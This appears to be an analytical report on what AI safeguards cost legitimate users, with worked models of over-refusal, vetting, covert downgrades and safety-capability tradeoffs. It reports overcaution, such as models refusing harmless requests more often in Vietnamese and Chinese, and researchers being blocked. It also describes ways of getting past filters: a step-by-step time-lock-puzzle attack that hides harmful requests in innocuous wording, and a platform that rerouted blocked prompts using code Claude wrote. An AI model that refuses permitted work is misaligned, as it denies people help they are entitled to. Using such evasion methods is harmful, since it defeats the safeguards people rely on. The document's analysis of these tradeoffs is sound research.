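The abstract's claim that non-English users "consistently bear a higher Safety Cost" holds for only two of the four models. Llama shows almost no gap on average, and English speakers did worse with Qwen3. With 300 prompts per language, chance could produce a gap of seven or eight points between two languages, so the three larger gaps in the table are probably real.

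Yoon and colleagues attribute the Qwen3 result to safety training that doesn't take effect outside English, which leaves those users exposed to more harmful answers. Their figures give this limited support. Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of harmful prompts in English and to between 3.5% (Chinese) and 10.2% in the other languages. They also describe a "double penalty", in which speakers of a language get weaker protection as well as a greater loss of usefulness. For Gemma and Qwen2.5, safety training reduced unsafe answers by at most 2.5 points less in any other language than in English, so the penalty for those speakers is almost entirely the loss of usefulness.

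Even that loss is relative, because the judge preferred the safety-trained Gemma to the unprotected one in every language when averaged over the three prompt sets, by a wide margin in English and a narrower one elsewhere. Suppressing the refusal direction probably damaged the model, since Gemma's average on a set of ordinary multilingual tests fell from 66.0% to 62.2%. The comparison is therefore much better evidence that the effect of safety training differs between languages than of how large the loss is in any one of them. On 300 ordinary instructions that should trigger no safeguard, the gap vanished for Qwen2.5 and shrank to 6.2 points for Gemma, so most of it is tied to requests that look dangerous.

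Refusals explain a large part of the gap on the hardest prompts. Gemma refused 22% of these in English, 37% in Chinese and 53% in Vietnamese, and its unprotected version refused none. On the two easier sets, refusal rates differed little between languages, and the judge mostly marked the safety-trained answers down because they contained less usable information. Some of these differences are slight. In one example, both versions explained correctly how to test security cameras, and the judge preferred the unprotected answer because it listed a few more checks.

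The researchers also trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model from the same starting point, one with 20,000 safety examples in English and the other with ordinary examples instead. This comparison did not require editing refusals out of a finished model. The loss in capability was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages, so English speakers bore more of the loss when all the safety data was in English. The experiment covered only one small model, but it suggests that who bears the loss depends on the developer's choice of training data, and that a developer who measured the distribution could change it.

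### Health researchers during an outbreak

In April 2026 a cruise ship left Argentina carrying Andes hantavirus, a rare virus. By May 12 it had caused 11 confirmed or probable cases and three deaths among the 147 passengers and crew, according to KFF's *The Hantavirus Outbreak Is a Test Case for the U.S. Public* (2026). The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which is based largely on Wall Street Journal reporting, states that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak.

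That single sentence is the whole account, and it doesn't give a date, the number of researchers or what they asked. The setting was probably the cruise ship outbreak, though the article doesn't name it. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* reports that the CDC's parent department disabled its employees' access to Claude earlier in 2026, after President Trump declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", so it is unclear how CDC staff were using Claude at all. If a safeguard blocked the researchers in the spring, it must have been an older and narrower one, because Fable 5 and its very broad biology filter came later.

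The case would matter even if only a handful of researchers were affected, because other people lose too. A programmer who gets a weaker answer wastes an afternoon, but a delay in identifying who was exposed to a virus could affect people who have never used an AI model and wouldn't appear in any count of blocked requests. OpenAI apparently had this kind of loss in mind. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI executives told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, so as not to block health researchers.

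### Trusted access moves the cost to vetting

A classifier that sees only the request has to treat the CDC and an impostor alike. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), a workshop paper, argues that this leads systems to refuse some legitimate requests and answer some harmful ones. It proposes that the system first detect a grey-zone question, then obtain real-world information about the user and use it to decide whether to answer. Vetting is also a burden, but it falls once, before the work starts, instead of at every blocked request.

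OpenAI runs such a programme for biology. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, it acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Select institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI can request an application through their account representative. OpenAI then reviews the institution's governance, biosafety and security controls, and intended use of the models. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block anything related to weaponisation or other acute risks. The ordinary usage policies still apply, and OpenAI monitors the accounts for abuse.

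Anthropic's counterpart is the Life Sciences Verification Program. In August 2026, The Next Web reported, the company promised that trusted access would eventually give vetted researchers the help that Fable 5's biology classifier still blocked. In cybersecurity, Anthropic began with vetted access. Under Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could secure their own software. Other companies could not get even a restricted version until Fable 5 came out in June.

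These conditions leave some people out without anyone deciding to exclude them. An independent researcher has no institution to vouch for them and no account representative to ask. A small laboratory may have both and still find the process too expensive. If an institution spends *F* on documents, security controls and contracts, and a further *v* on checking each of its *n* researchers, the cost per researcher is

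$$\frac{F}{n}+v$$

Suppose *F* is $50,000, an invented figure. That is $100 per scientist for a drug company with 500 scientists and $25,000 for a laboratory with two. The drug company will apply, and the small laboratory will probably keep using the weaker model, although its research may be no riskier than the company's.

Some foreign researchers face a harder barrier because Anthropic doesn't offer its services in their countries. Even where it does, access can end suddenly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes customers' frustration at the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Vetted organisations using Mythos 5 lost access too, just as Anthropic was hoping to extend the model to more businesses.

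### Scientists whose purpose nobody could establish

Vetting rests on the assumption that a careful reviewer can tell a legitimate researcher from a dangerous one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. It describes five cases in which working scientists, or services acting for them, used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and doesn't assert that any of them intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company kept them anonymous partly because it was unsure what the scientists were trying to do.

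The classifiers performed very differently across the five cases:

- A grant application proposed making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The classifier blocked it. The work was to take place at a military institute, although the application presented the researchers as civilians.
- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because the classifiers on stronger models blocked such work, all of it ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which gave mostly clerical help.
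- A customer of an account reseller had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system, in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, and the classifier let it through.
- Two researchers worked on redesigning venoms and toxins, mostly with medical aims such as painkillers. The classifier barely interfered, because Anthropic had built it to keep novices from known weapons.

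A sincere scientist would have an innocent explanation for each project. Anthropic also cites Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive work, so they would have passed an interview without lying. A vetting programme therefore has to judge institutions as well as people, and it can't rely on an institution's prestige, since the bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context.

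Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" in these areas, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its strongest biological capabilities. The cases support the first claim better than the second. They show that similar-looking requests can serve opposite ends, but none tested whether vetting would have told them apart. All the evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells trusted access, and outsiders can't check it because the names are missing. Anthropic's stated reason for banning the toxin researchers is that they used Claude from an unsupported region.

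The regional ban also harms innocent people. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Those scientists had broken the company's rules by using Claude, but a colleague in a supported country would have been allowed to use it for the same work. They lose access to the whole model because of where they live and who employs them. That may be justified if the institutions can't be trusted, but it is still a loss caused by the safeguard, and false positive rates don't include it.

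### The downgrade that users could not see

Unlike people who fail vetting, the AI developers who got Fable 5's secretly weakened answers in June 2026 did not know they had been denied anything. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) traces the dispute to one paragraph in the model's 319-page system card. Critics found the paragraph within hours of the release.

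Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it appalling to lose access to a tool for his work in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the policy strengthened the argument that talk of AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research while weakening it for others who tried to do the same. Howard's objection would apply even if Anthropic refused such requests openly, because the company would still gain from a safeguard that restricts its competitors.

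Anthropic had argued that the restriction would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. When it apologised and made the safeguard visible, it expected more false positives, so the change probably increased the number of people affected. Making it visible was still the better policy, because secrecy had limited what users could do.

A user who sees a fallback can rephrase the request, complain, ask for a refund or take the work to another company. A user who gets a hidden downgrade can't tell which answer to complain about, and may blame their own prompt or the limits of the technology. Customers who don't know why a tool failed don't press the company to fix the safeguard, so the company has little commercial reason to make it more accurate.

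Outside testers couldn't measure the loss either. At the 0.03% trigger rate, only 3 queries in 10,000 would get a downgraded answer. If the downgrade made an answer 30 percentage points more likely to fail, a tester who ran 10,000 typical queries would see about one extra failure, too few to distinguish from chance. Prompts chosen to look like AI development would trigger the safeguard more often, but the tester still couldn't tell which ones had triggered it and would have no version without the safeguard for comparison. Only Anthropic could measure the loss, and it had decided that users should not notice it.

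### Four answers to who should pay

One answer is that the fields that create the risk should bear the burden. If virology can produce a pandemic, virologists can reasonably accept some friction, much as they already accept the expense of high-containment laboratories. It would be odd to put that burden on novelists instead. But virologists and security engineers also provide most of the protection against these harms, so restricting their work makes everyone less safe, as the CDC account illustrates. The principle also doesn't explain much of the loss that users bear now, because that loss falls on people outside dangerous fields, such as Vietnamese speakers who ask Gemma harmless questions.

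Another view is that the developer should pay, since it profits from the model and decides how the safeguards work. It could vet users for free, compensate them for mistaken blocks, or at least not charge for those requests. Anthropic currently charges for some blocked requests. If a developer passed these costs on through its prices, that wouldn't be a serious defect, because higher prices would spread the loss over all customers instead of leaving it with a few.

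A more serious problem is that a developer that pays only for mistaken blocks will want to block less. The best threshold for blocking, *B*/(*B* + *H*), weighs the cost *B* of blocking a harmless request against the cost *H* of answering a harmful one. A company doesn't feel all of either cost. If it bears a share *b* of the first, through lost sales and refunds, and a share *h* of the second, through lawsuits and a damaged reputation, the threshold that suits it best is

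$$p>\frac{bB}{bB+hH}$$

This threshold matches the best one for society only if *b* and *h* are equal. In the earlier example, a harmful answer is as bad as 999 mistaken blocks, so the right threshold is about 0.1%. A company that bears half the cost of mistaken blocks and a hundredth of the cost of misuse would block only above 4.8%, which is far too lax. With the shares reversed, it would block anything above 0.002%, which would hurt its users. Secrecy pushes *b* towards zero. A rule that makes developers pay for mistaken blocks therefore needs a matching rule on liability for misuse, though a catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay.

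Accident law offers a third approach. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should aim to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Liability should therefore fall on whoever can avoid those costs most cheaply, which makes fault less important.

The developer is nearly always best placed to fix crude errors. Anthropic's August rewrite of its biology classifier removed most biology fallbacks, which patients could not have done by rewording their questions. Similarly, a Thai speaker can't retrain Gemma to close the language gap. For real dual-use work, the institution may be best placed to act, because it already knows its staff and what happens in its laboratories, and can vouch for them with little extra effort. A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model can do little about damage that tamper-resistant training did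 before release, so responsibility for that loss also falls to the developer.

Calabresi's principle fits this problem better than the others, but it addresses efficiency, not fairness. Few people would think it fair to make a small laboratory bear a loss just because it could avoid the loss cheaply by giving up a line of research. Applying the principle also requires knowing what each party's precautions would cost. Developers have most of that information, and they have an interest in describing their own precautions as expensive.

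Finally, if blocking a dangerous request protects everyone, the public could share the cost through taxes. This could fund vetting for small laboratories, or a public service that checks researchers for several companies, and would remove the fixed cost that now shuts small laboratories out. Some measures would also reduce reliance on the models' safeguards. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report with nine strategies directed at a range of actors, and the Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, recommends faster outbreak detection through methods such as wastewater monitoring and genetic sequencing. Stopping every risky question would matter less if health services could detect an attack sooner.

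Taxpayers may fairly ask why they should subsidise the safety of a private company's product. Government involvement also brings political risk. Within a few months in 2026, one part of the US government cut health officials off from Claude and another caused the suspension of Anthropic's best models for every customer. NOTUS quotes a Food and Drug Administration employee who expected the cutoff to "wipe out 18 months of efforts". If the same government ran a vetting service, it could use it to punish a company or a university.

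The evidence suggests that who should bear a loss depends on the kind of loss. Developers should bear the losses when their safeguards block requests that nobody wants blocked, because they cause those mistakes and can fix them. Vetting users for dual-use work is closer to a public good, and leaving each laboratory to pay for it favours the largest ones. Honest users in risky fields would still have to identify themselves and accept monitoring, which is a burden, but a much smaller one than losing access to the model.

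### Why a developer may lose by paying alone

A developer might accept all this and still not act on it. Suppose strict safeguards reduce a company's liability and improve its reputation, which is worth *g* after costs, but the company loses customers worth *m* to a laxer rival if it alone is strict. The table shows the company's gain compared with both companies being lax.

| | Rival is strict | Rival is lax |
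|---|---|---|
| **Company is strict** | *g* | *g* − *m* |
| **Company is lax** | *m* | 0 |

If *m* is larger than *g*, the company does better by being lax whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both are lax and end up with 0, although both would have preferred *g*. This is a prisoner's dilemma. More accurate classifiers reduce *m* because they give fewer legitimate customers a reason to leave, which removes some of the conflict between safety and competition.

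The chikungunya case is an example of switching. The application reached Anthropic through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. After Claude began blocking their requests, the platform's developer built a mechanism that sent sensitive prompts to a competitor's more permissive model. One test of the software failed if such a prompt reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer presented the task as a fix for over-refusal. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, and the operator returned within days.

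Anthropic did not want these particular customers, so the episode is weak evidence of how much legitimate business a strict company loses. It does show that one company's safeguard may protect the public less than its block rate suggests, because a determined user can get the answer elsewhere. Honest users of the strict model still bear the safeguard's full burden.

If common rules required every major developer to block the same narrow set of requests, none would lose customers by doing so, and a researcher vetted once could use the result with several companies. The United States currently has few such rules. In *Anthropic report*, a physician's commentary on the September cases, Gounder (2026) stresses that Anthropic blocked the requests voluntarily and that no law required it to. Gounder also sees gaps in the screening of DNA orders and in federal rules on risky research, where a check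 would catch dangerous work regardless of which model helped to plan it. According to Common Dreams, Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, also complained that the country is relying on AI companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily.

Rules can also make the loss worse. The Belfer Center warns that overreaching regulation could slow biomedical innovation, while weak regulation could permit catastrophic misuse. A law that listed forbidden subjects would be as crude as Fable 5's first biology classifier and much slower to correct. It would also do little about open-weight models already in circulation or developers in countries that didn't adopt it. Careless drafting is another risk. The June export controls targeted foreign nationals but took the models away from Americans as well.

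These objections are strongest against rules that prescribe how a safeguard must work. A rule could instead set a minimum level of protection against the most dangerous requests and require each company to publish how often it blocks harmless ones, by field and by language. Companies could then compete to meet that minimum with the fewest mistaken blocks, and could retrain a bad classifier in weeks without waiting for a change in the law.

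## Is the tradeoff fundamental?

Competition between companies can remove only the losses that somebody knows how to avoid. Whether a loss is avoidable depends on its source, and the total splits into three parts:

$$L=L_{\text{identical}}+L_{\text{mistakes}}+L_{\text{training}}$$

- *L*<sub>identical</sub> comes from legitimate and harmful requests with identical content.
- *L*<sub>mistakes</sub> comes from requests that do differ, when a classifier or a model trained to refuse misses the difference.
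- *L*<sub>training</sub> is the damage to unrelated skills when a developer changes a model's weights.

The only unavoidable loss occurs when legitimate and malicious users send identical requests, and it is unavoidable only for safeguards that use only the text. Better methods, such as Anthropic's rewritten biology classifier and orthogonal gradient projection, have reduced the other losses.

The loss of virology knowledge through unlearning is harder to classify. It is training damage, but virology is closely related to the hazard. Whether a better method could avoid this loss depends on whether the useful and the hazardous knowledge rely on the same skills.

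### A thousand identical requests

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* gives an example of a question that could be harmless or harmful: which features of a virus's surface proteins do human antibodies recognise? A vaccine designer needs the answer, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus so that antibodies miss it.

Suppose 1,000 people send this exact question, 990 for legitimate purposes and 10 to do harm. A text-only filter receives the same input every time, so it has to treat them all alike. Blocking 30% of the requests at random wouldn't help, because it would stop about 3 harmful users and 297 legitimate ones, the same ratio as in the whole group.

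Let *B* be the benefit of answering a legitimate user and *H* the harm from answering a harmful one. Answering everyone is worth 990*B* − 10*H*, and blocking everyone is worth nothing. Blocking is therefore better when 10*H* is greater than 990*B*, which means that the harm must be over 99 times the benefit. This is the rule behind a classifier's threshold, which is to block when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, where *p* is the probability that a request is harmful. Here it also sets a minimum cost. Compared with a safeguard that could read minds, a text-only filter loses at least

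$$\min\big(pH,\;(1-p)B\big)$$

per request. If *H* is 200*B*, the developer should block the question, and 990 people lose an answer. If *H* is 50*B*, the developer should answer it and accept the harm from 10 people. No improvement in the classifier changes either result.

The size of *H* depends on what else is available to an attacker. Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks and illustrates it with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model find this flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would get a high rating. The same jailbreak would now rate zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw. The unavoidable loss can therefore shrink as tools spread, if the developer updates its rules. It can also grow when a new model can do something that no other tool can.

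Anthropic's cybersecurity rules also weigh harm against benefit. Defenders regularly practise evading antivirus software and copying data out of a network, but Anthropic prohibits both on Fable 5 because they could cause harm and are often used in real attacks. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful penetration testing differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, but the text of a request can't establish either.

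### How vetting changes the odds

A developer with information about its users can split the 1,000 requests into groups with different values of *p*. Suppose a vetting programme approves 80% of the legitimate users, or 792 people, and the developer answers only approved users. The table shows the result when *H* is 200*B*. At that ratio, the best policy without vetting is to block everyone.

| Harmful users approved | Harmful share of approved users | Net benefit |
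|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 792*B* |
| 1 | 0.13% | 592*B* |
| 3 | 0.38% | 192*B* |
| 4 | 0.50% | −8*B* |

Four mistaken or fraudulent approvals out of ten are enough to make vetting worse than blocking everyone. In general, if the programme approves a share *a* of legitimate users and a share *f* of harmful ones, answering the approved group is worthwhile when

$$\frac{a}{f}>\frac{pH}{(1-p)B}$$

Legitimate users have to pass vetting about twice as often as harmful ones at *H* = 200*B*, and about 101 times as often at *H* = 10,000*B*. Under the stricter standard, a programme that approves 80% of legitimate users could approve no more than 0.8% of harmful ones. Checking identity papers might meet the looser standard but would probably fail the stricter one, since an attacker can get an approved account with a single stolen login. Against a state programme like Biopreparat, whose scientists could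 have passed an interview honestly, the ratio of pass rates would be close to 1 and vetting would achieve little.

Vetting can also hurt people who don't go through it. Suppose *H* is only 50*B*. The best text-only policy is then to answer everyone, for a net benefit of 490*B*. If vetting approves 792 legitimate users and one harmful one, the remaining group contains 198 legitimate users and nine harmful ones. Harmful users now make up 4.3% of that group instead of 1%, so the developer should block the group. The net benefit rises to 742*B*, but 198 legitimate users lose answers they used to get.

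*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* similarly distinguishes between requiring verification only when the system would otherwise refuse, which gives users an extra option, and requiring it for questions the system now answers, which restricts access they already have. The paper argues that the burden would be small even if a badly calibrated system required verification for every question about pathogens, because this would affect an estimated 0.85% of queries. That burden would fall mainly on people who study pathogens. The paper also puts the price of an online identity check at under $2 per user, but such a check confirms a user's name without establishing their purpose.

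### Mathematical limits on filtering

If two requests differ, it might seem that a good enough filter could always tell them apart. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this isn't always possible for a filter that runs much faster than the model it protects. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of locking a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. The key to the message comes from

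$$r^{2^t}\bmod n$$

where *n* is the product of two large prime numbers. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can use them as a shortcut. Anyone else has to square *r* and take the remainder *t* times in a row, and extra computers don't speed this up. An attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't.
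2. The attacker generates an innocent-looking prompt with a language model, using the locked request in place of the random numbers that normally decide between words.
3. The filter finds nothing unusual and passes the prompt on.
4. The model recovers the numbers from the wording, solves the puzzle and carries out the request.

To the filter, such a prompt looks just like a harmless one, so it faces the same choice as with the 1,000 identical requests.

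The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, that harmless prompts vary a lot, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. It also assumes a model that carries out the last step without being told to. This assumption matters most for real systems, because if a user openly asked an ordinary model to decode a hidden message, the filter could detect that instruction and block it. Ball and colleagues construct a model that needs no such instruction, and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They show that some models can't be protected by prompt filters alone, but not that Claude or GPT-6 Astra is one of them.

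Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. In 2016 an attacker stole over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. Their warning matters more to a company that runs somebody else's model and can't rule out a hidden mechanism than to a developer that trained its own.

They prove a similar result for filters that read the answer, even when the filter has more computing power than the model. This result applies only when the harm is invisible in the answer itself. Their practical example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. Instructions for making a nerve agent are different, because a chemist can recognise them. The result therefore has little bearing on the weapons and hacking requests that most misuse classifiers target.

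Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come only from filters outside the model. Anthropic's newer classifiers already include a probe that reads the model's activations, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The theorem also concerns harmful requests that get through, and gives no estimate of how many harmless ones a working filter must block. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) addresses that question more directly by proving that limiting what harmful users can infer from a model's answers also limits what legitimate users can learn about overlapping subjects.

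### Steering: a linear gain and a quadratic loss

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) studies steering, also called representation engineering. This safeguard adds a fixed vector to a model's activations at chosen layers to push the model towards a behaviour such as refusing harmful instructions. The strength of the steering is a number, *r*.

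They measure alignment as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one. If this score is *b*<sub>0</sub> without steering, then with steering it is at least

$$\tanh\big(k_1r+\operatorname{artanh}(b_0)\big)$$

where *k*<sub>1</sub> reflects how well the vector separates aligned answers from misaligned ones. For an unrelated question that the model would answer correctly with probability *P*<sub>0</sub>, the probability of a correct answer is, with high probability, at most

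$$\frac{P_0}{P_0+(1-P_0)\,\alpha\,\big(1+\tfrac12k_2^2r^2\big)}$$

where α is between 0 and 1 and *k*<sub>2</sub> measures how much noise the steering adds. At low strengths, the first expression usually rises in proportion to *r* and the second falls in proportion to *r*². Doubling the strength then roughly doubles the gain in alignment and quadruples the loss of helpfulness, so gentle steering is a much better bargain than strong steering.

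Test results from two 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 matched these curves. A strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the behaviours that Wolf and colleagues tested, and they judged the loss of performance on questions about subjects such as international law and medical genetics "still not too great".

The theorem is weaker than the curves suggest. In these experiments, α was at most 0.5 and *k*<sub>2</sub> was between 0.33 and 0.66. With those values, the upper limit on correct answers doesn't fall below *P*<sub>0</sub> until the strength reaches at least 2.1, or 4.3 when *k*<sub>2</sub> is 0.33. Any loss at lower strengths is an experimental result that the theorem doesn't require.

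The result also depends on the assumption that, on unrelated questions, steering makes correct and incorrect answers more or less likely at random. Wolf and colleagues point out that fine-tuning takes many small steps and needn't add this kind of noise, which gives it an advantage in preserving helpfulness. Their tradeoff is therefore good evidence about steering, but it doesn't show that refusal training has to reduce helpfulness as much. It also doesn't apply to a classifier that doesn't change the activations.

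### The geometry of the alignment tax

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a more general theory. It assumes that making a model safer means moving its activations in one direction, and that each skill also has a direction in which it improves fastest. For a single skill, the tax rate is

$$\tau=\cos^2\varphi$$

where φ is the angle between the two directions. For several skills, τ measures how much of the safety direction lies within the space that the skills' directions span. A developer who won't give up any skill can move the model only at right angles to all of them, as orthogonal gradient projection tries to do with a model's weights. This still allows a share √(1 − τ) of the largest possible safety gain. At a tax rate of 0.1 the share is 95%, and even at 0.75 it is half.

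The name "tax rate" is a little misleading, because the cosine is squared and the rate is therefore the same whether the two directions agree or oppose each other. If they agree, by Young's definitions a move towards safety improves the skill, much as a polite prompt improved the programming scores of larger models in 2021. The rate measures how closely safety and a skill are linked, and the sign of the cosine determines whether a move towards safety worsens or improves the skill.

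Young also predicts what happens as models grow. A small model has to represent many unrelated things in a limited number of dimensions, so some directions overlap by accident. If *m* unrelated skills have random directions in a space of *d* dimensions, then approximately

$$\tau=\tau_0+\frac{m}{d}$$

With 100 such skills, the accidental part is 2.4% in a model with 4,096 dimensions and 0.6% in one with 16,384. It doesn't shrink if the number of skills grows as fast as the number of dimensions. The other part, τ<sub>0</sub>, comes from skills that truly overlap with the hazard, and making the model larger doesn't remove it.

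This theory can be tested, but Young reports no experiments. It covers small changes and average behaviour, not deliberate attacks. It also treats safety as one direction or a few, though Young acknowledges that distinguishing a chemistry homework question from a request for synthesis help may require more directions.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, give a reason to doubt that safety has its own directions. In five open-weight models, they found the main directions in which alignment or safety training had moved the weights. They then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples, and removed the part of the resulting weight change that lay along those directions. The models became less harmful but also got worse at mathematics. Removing random directions reduced harm about as much, with a smaller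 loss of mathematical skill.

These results suggest that a simple filter cannot remove the harm from a training update, but they are compatible with the success of orthogonal gradient projection, which protects chosen skills instead of isolating the harm. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu et al. (2026) prove that a related method preserves a model's core capabilities while making it safer, and report no loss of accuracy on general tasks. Young describes their results less favourably, reporting losses below 1% on most benchmarks, with exceptions in mathematics and coding.

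### Conflicts between training examples

A different theory looks at the training data instead of directions inside the model. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, consider a user who fine-tunes a model on a new task and mixes in safety examples to keep it safe. They prove that the resulting loss on the new task is at most

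$$\lambda\sum_{x}D(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu_{\text{safe}}(x)\,\|\,\mu_{\text{task}}(x)\big)$$

The sum covers only prompts *x* that appear in both sets of data. *D*(*x*) is the frequency of a prompt among the safety examples, λ is the weight of those examples in training, and the KL divergence measures how much the right answer differs between the two sets. If no prompt appears in both sets, the sum is zero and the user loses nothing.

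This result is fairly hopeful, despite the word "fundamental" in the title, because it sets a maximum for the loss without proving that any loss must occur. A conflict arises only where the same prompt calls for two different answers, which is again the problem of identical requests. But the proof assumes that the model can learn both sets of answers perfectly and that training finds the best solution.

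Real training falls short of this. When Chen, Shen and colleagues tested the theory on Llama-2-7B, the loss was smallest for a programming task, which had little in common with the general instructions they used as alignment data, and larger for a task made of similar general instructions. This broadly agrees with the theory, although the formula counts only prompts that are the same in both sets, and similar subjects were apparently enough to cause a loss. The alignment data also consisted of ordinary tasks such as summarising and reasoning, so the experiment didn't measure how much capability is lost by preserving refusals.

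Results with real safety methods vary too much to reflect a fixed tradeoff between safety and capability. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tested SafeLoRA, a fine-tuning method meant to preserve safety. It made Llama models safer but consistently less capable. On one science dataset, however, it made a Qwen model both less safe and less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning did. Because the method failed to preserve safety in that case, the lost accuracy can't have been necessary for safety.

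### Do useful and hazardous knowledge share the same skills?

Even perfect training might not be able to separate a hazardous ability from a legitimate one that relies on the same skills. Young's example is persuasive writing. Persuasive and manipulative writers both have to work out what readers believe, choose a framing that moves them and anticipate their objections. Young suggests that advanced chemistry may also overlap with the ability to reason about making dangerous compounds. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* makes a similar point about strong programming skills, which are valuable for ordinary work but can also be used in attacks.

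One reply is that causing serious harm often requires particular facts and protocols as well as general skill. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* divides work with a dangerous pathogen into components such as obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and operating specialised equipment. Experts could rate how often each component serves harmless purposes and restrict only the riskiest. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by listing the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. The paper concedes that, for some hazards, harmless work may also need every component.

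Experience with data filtering partly supports this reply. O'Brien and colleagues kept hazardous biology out of their models with little effect on general scores, although they didn't test virology separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could use alignment methods for censorship, adds that simple keyword filters remove specific facts or historical events more easily than abstract concepts. Both findings make sense if filtering works best on things a model learns mostly from identifiable documents. A model can learn persuasion from almost any argument, so there is no such set of documents to remove.

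Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans and other eukaryotes out of the genome model's training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing genomes can improve some of its dual-use capabilities. This suggests that removing the data for one use left the model with general skills, learned from other genomes, that it could apply to these viruses. But nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the lost capability came back.

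Separating a hazardous protocol from the rest of biology would protect the legitimate work of most biologists, but not that of a vaccine researcher who needs the protocol itself. Rathi and Radford note that filtering is therefore hard to get right for dual-use knowledge, because the developer wants to control what each user can access. This is the same problem as with the 1,000 identical requests, and solving it depends on how well the developer can tell who is asking.

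### What evidence would count against each answer

The strongest argument that the tradeoff is fundamental comes from cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers may ask for the same exploit in the same words. Finding flaws is also part of programming well, so a developer can't remove the skill without making the model a worse programmer. This view would be much weaker if a model lost the ability to write exploits, didn't regain it after fine-tuning, and still debugged and repaired software as well as it did without safeguards.

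The best argument that the tradeoff is mostly due to current methods comes from biology, where a rewritten classifier restored many everyday health answers and selective unlearning reduced the disruption to other knowledge. This argument would be weaker if large models could work out the removed protocols from general science. Developers would then have to remove the general science too, and the loss to legitimate users would grow with the model's ability.

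Young proposes a test for both cases. Researchers would apply the same safety training to models of several sizes from one family and measure the overlap with each skill. If the overlap with virology kept shrinking as the models grew, it would be mostly accidental. If it levelled off well above zero, better engineering alone would be unlikely to remove it.

A company could measure how much of the loss from its classifier comes from mistakes that a better one would avoid. It could take a random sample of the legitimate requests the classifier blocked and ask experts how many of them a harmful user might plausibly have sent word for word. If the answer for biology were 10%, a better classifier could avoid most of the loss. If it were 90%, nearly all further improvement would have to come from knowing more about the user.
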